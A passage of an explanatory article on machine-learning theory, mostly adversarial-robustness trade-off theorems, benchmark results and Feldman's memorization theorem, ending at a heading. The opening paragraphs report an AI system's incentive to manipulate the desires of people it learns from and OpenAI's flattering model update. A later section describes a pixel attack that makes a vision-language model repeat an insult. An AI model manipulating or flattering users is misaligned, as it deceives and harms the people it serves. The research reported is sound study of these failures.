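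The problem can get worse when a system influences the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that after manipulative advertisements, a program may naively infer from people's purchases that they love the product. They show that even a program that is uncertain about this inference may have an incentive to manipulate. Suppose satisfying a person's existing wishes is worth 1, and a program could instead create a new desire so easy to satisfy that doing so would be worth 20. If the program assigns only a 10% probability to the new desire counting as the person's own, creating it still has an expected value of 2, which is more than satisfying the existing wishes.

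Poor ratings probably explain most of what went wrong at OpenAI. A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction, and raters with time to check facts would presumably have marked down much of the flattery. Some of the company's expert testers had also felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it released the update anyway, partly because users in its trials seemed to like it. Non-identifiability explains only why collecting more thumbs-up ratings could not have exposed the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' doubts should count for more than its users' approval, and the ratings did not determine that choice.

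## Theorems on the cost of resisting adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Changes too small for a person to notice can fool very accurate image classifiers, even when the right answer is undisputed, as with a photograph of a dog. Several theorems concern the trade-offs involved in preventing these errors.

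To define "slightly" exactly enough for a proof, theorists choose a way of measuring distance and a limit, ε, on the size of the change. For images they mostly use the max norm, which lets an attacker change every number in the input by up to ε. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and researchers often set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031. The main alternative is straight-line distance, which combines all the changes, so changing all 3,072 numbers by 0.031 moves a picture by about 1.7.

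Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right however the attacker changes them within the limit. It cannot exceed standard accuracy, the share of unchanged inputs the classifier gets right, because the attacker may leave an input alone. The usual defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the worst change to each training example and adjusts the model to classify the changed example correctly.

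### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which robustness must lower standard accuracy. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

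Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature points to the right label 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a max-norm limit of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label by that amount, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same limit is too small for the attacker to change the reliable feature from +1 to −1.

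The following bound applies to every classifier. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on unchanged examples whose reliable feature matches the label, and e₂ its error rate on unchanged examples whose reliable feature does not.

1. The overall error rate is δ = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂, and standard accuracy is 1 − δ.
2. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label. An example whose reliable feature is right now looks exactly like an unchanged example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only if it would get that other example wrong, which happens at rate e₂.
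3. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples whose reliable feature is wrong right at rate e₁.
4. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁.
5. Multiplying δ by p/(1 − p) gives p·e₂ + p²/(1 − p)·e₁. This is at least as large as the accuracy in step 4, because p is at least one half.

Hence

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound forces no loss, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches 95% on both measures. More data or computing power would not help, since the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

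The theorem assumes that a classifier can reach near-perfect accuracy only by using features the attacker can reverse. As Zhao explains, a robust classifier needs features that still predict the label after the allowed change. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in handwritten 5s and 7s. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way put weight even on pixels that had little correlation with the digit, while one trained adversarially ignored pixels below a certain correlation. When they used ordinary training and included more of the weak pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. Real images therefore contain such features, but a more flexible classifier might reach the same accuracy without them.

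### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. The equation holds for any classifier and any data, because an attack succeeds either on an input the classifier already got wrong or on one it got right near the boundary. The equation doesn't imply a conflict, since both parts could be zero.

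To show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures. The example depends on the true label changing within the attacker's reach, which fits poorly with the usual idea of an adversarial example, where the attacker's change doesn't alter the correct answer.

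The equation has been more useful for designing defences. TRADES, a training method based on it, minimizes a stand-in for each part and lets the developer choose how much weight to give the boundary part. TRADES was the basis of the winning entry among about 2,000 submissions to a 2018 competition on attacks and defences.

### Why errors lie close by in high dimensions

Other theorems are based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. They proved that, for any classifier, the error rate limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error.

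On an ordinary globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface starts at a latitude of 78 degrees, far from most places. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts only 0.023 above the equator, and nearly all the surface lies within 0.03 of the equator. If a classifier misclassifies the points in that cap, a typical point is about 0.023 from an error. A cap keeps the errors as far away as possible on average, so other arrangements would put them closer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the distance to only about 0.048.

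This argument assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. A rule that classifies points by their distance from the centre makes no errors, and it resists any change smaller than half the gap between the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a near-perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data, although standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on it in high dimensions. The theorem therefore allows a classifier to be robust, but only if its error is very low.

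Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image is a point in a high-dimensional cube. Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that most inputs in such a cube have adversarial examples a short straight-line distance away, provided that no class is too concentrated. As the dimension grows, the guarantee becomes empty for max-norm attacks, the kind researchers usually test on images.

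The assumption about concentration is also doubtful for images. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates that handwritten digits stored as 784 pixels vary in only about 14 independent ways, and CIFAR-10 pictures in about 35. Data confined to such a low-dimensional surface are very concentrated.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a similar geometric argument to prove that convolutional networks, a common type of image network, have adversarial examples at any fixed depth when their weights are random. Its main assumption is about the network rather than the data, but training makes the weights far from random.

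### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's "universal law of robustness", published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2023, concerns a cost in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It uses the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. When L is small, a slight change to the input cannot alter the output much. Suppose a model with P parameters fits n training examples of d numbers each, and fits them more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

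L ≥ √(nd/P).

The proof starts from the fact that, if high-dimensional data are well spread out, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all data points. The chance that any one such function matches the noise in n labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly e^P noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, P has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

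CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. A model with 50,000 parameters might be able to fit them, but its Lipschitz constant L would be at least about 55. Bringing L down to about 1 would take 154 million parameters. These figures again depend on the assumption that the data spread out in all d dimensions. If only about 35 independent ways of varying are relevant, the requirement drops below 2 million.

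Developers can meet this requirement by building larger models, although having enough parameters does not guarantee that training produces a smooth function. The law also does not determine where the function is steep, and steepness far from any real input does no harm.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a more general result that does not depend on the number of parameters. If no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, making a predictor robust reduces its accuracy. For classifiers, standard error and robust error must add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. This bound holds for any data, so the dispute is over whether an accurate classifier can keep its boundary away from real images.

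### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that it can. For each picture in four collections, they found the closest training picture from a different class, measuring distance by the largest change to any one number:

| Collection | Usual limit ε | Smallest gap between training pictures | Smallest gap from test to training pictures |
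|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures. Every gap is more than twice the perturbation limit. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet are also typically far apart.

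If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker changes a dog picture by less than r, the picture is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a dog. This classifier makes no errors and resists any attack smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual limit on attack size. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They attribute the trade-off in the Tsipras model to its bell curves, which extend forever and so make the classes overlap.

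The measurements by Yang and colleagues are good evidence that the classes in these collections are farther apart than an attacker's changes to a picture can reach, but weaker evidence about pictures outside the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, whereas their theorem concerns everything the distribution can produce.

The Tsipras model shows how large that difference can be. If we draw 50,000 examples from the version with 10,000 weak features, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 30 times the 0.12 that the separation test requires. The sample would pass far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, yet no classifier for that task is both 99% accurate and robust. Nearly all pairs of examples are far apart by this measure in high dimensions, so large gaps between examples are little evidence of whether the underlying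 classes overlap.

Human vision is arguably better evidence that robust and accurate classifiers exist, because people easily recognize slightly altered photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier might match people but be less accurate than the best standard model.

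### Why training may not find the robust classifier

Even if the classes are fully separated, proving that a classifier exists does not show how to train it. The classifier in the proof relies on the distance to the nearest possible dog picture, including pictures nobody has taken. A developer can measure only the distance to pictures in the training set, and a new photograph of a dog may be closer to a training picture of a cat.

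Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with robust training methods did much better on the training pictures than on new ones. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the gap. The researchers take this as a sign that the methods are at fault, but a shortage of data could produce the same gap.

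There are theoretical reasons to suspect that robust classifiers are short of training data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues about two classes with bell-shaped distributions. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% standard error, but reaching the same robust error takes about √d/log d times as many examples, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. Ignoring constants, that is about seven times as many for data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10.

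Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that adversarial training can use its examples inefficiently. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, an attacker has many directions in which to leave it. Adversarial training protects a small ball around each training example, and covering the region around the whole surface can take a great many balls. Computing power could also be an obstacle, since theorists have constructed tasks where a robust classifier exists but is hard to compute.

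### Theorems that widen or narrow the trade-off

Later theorems show more exactly which data force a choice between standard and robust accuracy. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies classes whose data follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with equal variance in every direction. When two such classes are the same size, the classifier with the best standard accuracy also has the best robust accuracy against attacks limited by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but when their sizes differ, no classifier is best at both.

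Suppose one feature averages 1 in a class with 90% of the examples and −1 in the other class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The most accurate cutoff is −1.1, which gives an error rate of 7.0% on unaltered examples and 12.2% when an adversary can shift the feature by up to 0.5. The cutoff that minimizes error under those shifts is −2.2. It lowers the error rate under attack to 9.9% but raises the rate on unaltered examples to 8.9%, and the share of the smaller class that is correctly classified without an attack falls from 46% to 12%.

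Equal class sizes do not remove the conflict between standard and robust accuracy if some features are noisier than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies simplified versions of the networks behind chatbots. These models learn a new classification task from examples in their input. Adversarial training on many tasks brings them close to the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks, but it can lower their standard accuracy even with unlimited data.

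A two-feature example shows why. The first feature has an average equal to the label and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has an average of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, and the most accurate classifier gives the second ten times the weight of the first because its values are smaller. That classifier is right 92% of the time, but only 1% of the time against an attacker who can move the input by 0.51. The most robust classifier relies mainly on the first feature, which lowers standard accuracy to 85% and raises robust accuracy to 69%. The Tsipras model involves the same choice with more features.

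Javanmard and Mehrabi found a more favourable result for data that depend on a few hidden factors, as pictures seem to. If those factors affect the visible features strongly enough relative to the limit on the attacker's changes, the classifier with the best standard accuracy also becomes nearly optimal for robust accuracy as the number of features grows.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) also narrowed the trade-off in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They allow any classifier and assume that the balance between the two labels shifts steadily across the ideal boundary. The most robust classifier's boundary then lies within a distance proportional to √ε of the ideal one, or to ε if the ideal boundary is smooth.

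Morris and colleagues contrast this with the Tsipras result, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, but the bound derived above covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible because the constant in the new theorem can grow with the dimension, and in high dimensions a small movement of the boundary can pass over a large share of the data. The version for finite samples is also far from practical. With ten features and a limit of 0.1, it needs between 10^15 and 10^30 examples, ignoring constants.

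A month later, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) extended the trade-off to a broad family of distributions. Its proof generalizes the alternating strips. Where the more likely label changes over a narrow region, a classifier that gives the region its own label is open to attack near the edges, while one that gives it the surrounding label makes ordinary errors there. For a range of attack sizes, no learning method can reach the best possible rate of improvement in both standard and robust accuracy across the whole family.

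The loss in robustness can be small. In the example with one feature, the best possible excess robust error shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8), where n is the number of examples. For a method that also keeps the best rate for standard accuracy, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). With a million examples, and ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.6% and 1%. The theorem also assumes that the data fill the whole cube of possible inputs, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of it.

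## The benchmark record of adversarial training since 2018

The trade-off theorems do not settle whether a classifier of photographs must give up some standard accuracy to gain robust accuracy. Researchers have published hundreds of robust image classifiers since 2018, and their test results show how much standard and robust accuracy anyone has achieved together so far.

### The training loop and its cost

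Ordinary training usually leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a test of a network that classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but none of them under attack.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2018. The goal is to find weights that keep the loss low on the worst allowed version of each training picture:

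minimize, over the weights, the average of: the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of loss(x + δ, y).

Here x is a picture, y is its label, and δ may change each number in the picture by at most ε. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it. With a limit of 8/255, a typical loop works like this:

1. Add a small random change to the picture.
2. For each of the 3,072 numbers, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
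3. Cut back any total change that exceeds 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the changed picture, then start again with another one.

The search has to start afresh each time the weights change, because the worst attack changes too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a ten-round search makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust training also benefits from far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, and they trained their best network on about 300 million synthetic ones.

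### Why RobustBench fixed the attack

Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking the network and counting the pictures it still gets right. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the count can only overstate robustness.

Many published defences had only made the usual attacks fail. For example, if a network rounds its inputs, tiny changes have no effect on its output, so an attacker can't use them to work out which way to change the input. The adversarial examples still exist, and a different search can find them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A stronger set of attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and running one of those attacks from 30 random starting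 points reduced it to 7.4%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Each attack is tried only on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed. The first three use the network's gradients, which indicate how to change a picture to cause an error, while the last uses only the network's outputs. If the last attack finds many examples that the others missed, the gradients are probably misleading, and the software issues a warning. RobustBench doesn't accept networks that hide their gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimization problem for each input, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could bias the leaderboard.

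Critics have also questioned the size of the attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are so large that even simple detectors would catch nearly all of them. The limit also excludes some changes that people would find harmless. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifting a picture's colours while preserving its brightness cut networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. RobustBench is therefore a poor measure of practical security but a better test of the theorems, many of which concern the same kind of attack.

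### The best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024, with ordinary classifiers. Networks modified with *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique applied after adversarial training, topped the lists. When a feature's value is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, so that an attacker can't build up an error from many slight shifts.

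Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported the strongest result on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained very large networks on a collection of pictures from the web and beat the previous record by 11.4 percentage points. Their result is not among Bunzel's 186. An earlier high score came from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). The rows below that name no work come from the RobustBench leaderboard, except the row for the network with ordinary training, which Salvatore and colleagues tested.

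| | Year | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, limit 8/255** | | | |
| Ordinary training | | 0% | 94.8% |
| Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| With added unlabelled pictures | 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| With better data augmentation | 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| *MeanSparse* | 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| **ImageNet, limit 4/255** | | | |
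| *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* | 2022 | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| *MeanSparse* | 2024 | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 71.0% | 83.9% |

Robust and standard accuracy mostly rose together, so robustness did not require standard accuracy as low as that of the early robust networks. But part of the gap between robust and ordinary networks remained. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

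The best robust CIFAR-10 networks seem to lose much less accuracy, since ordinary networks of similar design score about 95% or 96%. But this comparison understates their loss, because only the robust networks trained on hundreds of millions of extra images.

The loss of standard accuracy also depends on the attack. When Bunzel looked at weaker CIFAR-10 attacks, limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5, the best network had 87.3% robust accuracy and 95.5% standard accuracy. A similar network has about the same standard accuracy after ordinary training.

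### The scaling study and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven image generators or settings of varying quality, and each network saw each picture only once. The researchers then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

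loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the pictures. The formula accurately predicted results for two sets of synthetic pictures that they had not used to fit it.

It also suggested that earlier networks were too large and trained on too little data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point. More computation then produced the 73.7% in the table.

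However, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This is up to a billion times the computation the researchers used for their best network.

Such a distant extrapolation is uncertain, and the ceiling applies only to one family of networks and one training method. The forecast that progress would be slow has held up better. *MeanSparse* added only 1.6 points to the CIFAR-10 record, and no later model appears in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. The defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) still modestly reduced standard accuracy.

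### Pictures that also fool people

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. To check this, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. They averaged about 64% correct, roughly 25 points lower than on the same pictures before the attack. If they had classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall score would have been 90.5%.

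This is very close to the predicted ceiling, but the match may be a coincidence. The attack was designed to fool the network, so 90.5% does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. Three judges from the research team are also a small and unrepresentative sample.

The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that too few judges could recognize the labelled object. The network and most of the people made the same wrong choice on 39% of these. Leaving out all 727 raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the people's estimated score to 96.5%.

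In these pictures, changes within the usual limit made people see a different class. This is also evidence against the argument by Yang and colleagues that image classes are too far apart for an attack to cross between them.

### Machine categories and human ones

Wrong labels affect only some of the errors. Salvatore and colleagues propose a more general cause, which is that a network's categories contain vastly more pictures than a person's. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise to people. By one measure, the pictures that an ordinary network accepted as members of a CIFAR-10 class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class.

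If a category extends in nearly every direction, any picture will be close to some part of it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which a category is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size.

For CIFAR-10-sized images, the total falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

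The researchers then compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had categories with fewer dimensions. The most robust still had about 250. In a few of their classes, the adjusted noise turned into a recognizable dog, deer or horse. Nobody had trained these networks to have smaller categories, so the pattern supports the theory. But adversarial training could reduce the dimensions and improve robustness without one causing the other. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the pattern. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident when they are right, so the threshold selects only the most extreme members of their categories.

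Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust networks do not necessarily classify pictures as people do. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed with high confidence. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

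Each of the four networks matched people's choices on 49–51% of the pictures made to expose its failures. These scores are less damning than they look, because each person's choice matches exactly one of the two networks being compared, so the four had to average 50%. One network could still have scored well if the others had scored lower, but none did.

Tests on 17 other robust networks, which the researchers did not use to make the pictures, provide stronger evidence. These networks' answers matched those of individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people's answers significantly more often. This does not contradict the networks' measured robustness, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only very close to its training pictures, and the generated pictures could be far from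 any real photograph.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) made a broader comparison, evaluating 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, many of which compare models with human behaviour or recordings from primate brains. Average similarity to the brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%. Some tests of how models use texture and shape predicted robust accuracy much better.

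### More computation at the time of use

Another way to resist attacks is to let a trained model compute for longer before it answers. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that longer reasoning reduced the success rate of many text attacks to almost zero. It helped much less against image attacks, whose success rate on one OpenAI model fell only from 46% to 39%, according to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

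McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack that has already distorted its perception. They tested three related models that answer questions about pictures, each with a different amount of adversarial training. Each had to describe a photograph of baseball players that also contained a written insult. An attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the insult, and in some runs the researchers told the model to ignore any text in the picture.

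They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the insult. After 300 rounds, the loss for the model with the most adversarial training was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. For the model with a moderate amount, it was 7.0 without the instruction and 7.2 with it. The attack succeeded against the model with no adversarial training despite the instruction. In a separate test, longer reasoning gave another model little protection until the researchers had retrained its vision component to resist attacks. Extra computation at the time of use therefore seems to depend on adversarial training to work, and can't yet replace it.

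### Telling the explanations apart

Robust classifiers have nearly always had lower standard accuracy than classifiers trained without adversarial examples. We would need evidence that photographs meet the assumptions of a trade-off theorem before concluding that the theorem explains this gap, because poor training, too little data or wrong labels could also cause it.

Poor training clearly explains part of the record. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a better training method raised one network's standard accuracy on ImageNet from 62.3% to 69.1% and its robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6%. Since both improved with the same design and data, the network had not yet reached any unavoidable trade-off between them.

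More data has also raised both robust and standard accuracy. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra real pictures, reached 66.6% robust and 92.2% standard accuracy. A deeper network from the same researchers, trained with only synthetic extra pictures, reached 64.6% and 88.5%. The ImageNet results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, but they increased network size and the amount of data together, so their results do not show how much each contributed. The scaling study separates the two effects better, and it predicts that increasing both would still leave about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures misclassified.

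In the experiment with human judges, invalid pictures made up 28% of the best network's errors under attack. The other 1,902 errors were on pictures that at least some judges could recognize. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that the attacks used in training also create invalid pictures. Training on these pictures teaches a network some wrong labels, which might reduce its standard accuracy too.

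The most direct way to measure the trade-off is to train the same network with and without adversarial training. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on ImageNet by about 10 points. But this can't show that the loss is unavoidable, since robust learning may need much more data than ordinary learning. A better test would be to train networks both ways on increasingly large datasets and check whether the difference in standard accuracy shrinks to zero. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the amount of data in adversarial training, but they trained no matching ordinary networks, and they forecast only robust accuracy.

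Human vision may also be weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. AutoAttack makes thousands of small adjustments to an image in response to one network's outputs and gradients, and nobody has been able to attack an individual person's vision in this way. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that such an attack might reveal weaknesses specific to each person. If so, people's true robust accuracy could be well below the 96.5% estimated from pictures designed to fool a machine.

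## Why rare examples may have to be memorized: the theorem and the removal experiments

A shortage of training data may explain why robust classifiers fall short, and it also affects ordinary classifiers not under attack. Neural networks commonly get 95–100% of their training examples right, including obviously mislabeled ones, even when they do much worse on new examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that a learner may have to memorize to be as accurate as possible if the data have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of case that together make up a sizeable share of the data. Machine-learning courses, by contrast, usually present memorization as the opposite of learning general patterns.

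### Leaving one example out

Feldman defines the label memorization of a training example by comparing networks that had the example in their training data with networks that did not:

memorization = P(right answer after training with the example) − P(right answer after training without it).

The probabilities reflect random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose a collection has only one photograph of a bee from below. If 95% of networks trained with this photograph label it correctly, but only 15% of networks trained without it do, its memorization score is 0.80. An ordinary photograph of a bee would score close to zero, because networks trained without it would also label it correctly.

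The score measures only memorization of the label, so a network can memorize that a particular photograph shows a bee without storing enough detail to redraw it. The average score over all training examples is, in expectation, almost exactly the network's accuracy on training examples minus its accuracy on new ones. A network that gets every training example right but only 76% of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

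### The price of ignoring a single example

In Feldman's model, the data are a mixture of many kinds of case, and every case of a given kind has the same correct label. The learner receives n examples but doesn't know how common each kind is. Each kind's frequency, α, comes at random from a list of possible frequencies. The argument then has four steps:

1. Some kinds turn up exactly once among the n examples. The chance of this is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1).
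2. Weighting each possible frequency by that chance gives the expected frequency of a kind that turned up once. Call it τ:

   τ = average of α²(1 − α)^(n−1) ÷ average of α(1 − α)^(n−1).

3. If the classifier gets such a kind wrong, it will be wrong whenever the kind turns up again. This adds τ to its expected error.
4. The classifier can't make up the loss elsewhere. The best learner already gets every kind in its training data right and makes the best possible guess about the others.

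Hence

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × expected number of single examples the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose an app learns from 1,000 labeled photographs whether a plant is safe to eat. Each kind of plant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and knowing the label of one kind doesn't help predict the label of another. Half of all photographs are of 500 uncommon kinds, each of which appears in 1 in 1,000 photographs. The other half are of 50,000 very rare kinds, each of which appears in 1 in 100,000. On average, about 184 of the uncommon kinds and 495 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once among the app's 1,000 photographs. In this example, τ is about 0.00028.

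If the app fits all 679 single examples, its error rate is about 34%, all of it from kinds it has never seen. If it tosses a coin for those 679 kinds, it gets half of them wrong and its error rate rises to about 43%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 184 uncommon kinds. Memorizing the other 495 improves accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. But the app has seen each of the 679 kinds only once, so it can't distinguish the two groups and has to memorize all the labels to get the benefit of the 184.

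The result depends on many kinds having a frequency near 1/n. If the first half of the photographs instead showed 50 common kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100, almost every example that was the only one of its kind would belong to a very rare kind. Ignoring all of those examples would then raise the error rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. Feldman also calculated the increase in error for a standard long-tailed pattern, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and ten labels, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. The lowest possible error rate is 15%, and a learner that merely guesses on those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

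Fitting a single example requires memorization only if the learner can't work out its label from the other examples. A network that has seen other birds, for example, might recognize a rare species as a bird without memorizing it. Some labels are wrong, but fitting a doubtful label is still the best strategy if it is more likely to be right than any other. If the given label has an 80% probability of being right and the next most likely one has 10%, ignoring the given label adds at least 0.7τ to the expected error, compared with at least τ if the label were certain.

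### Storing whole examples

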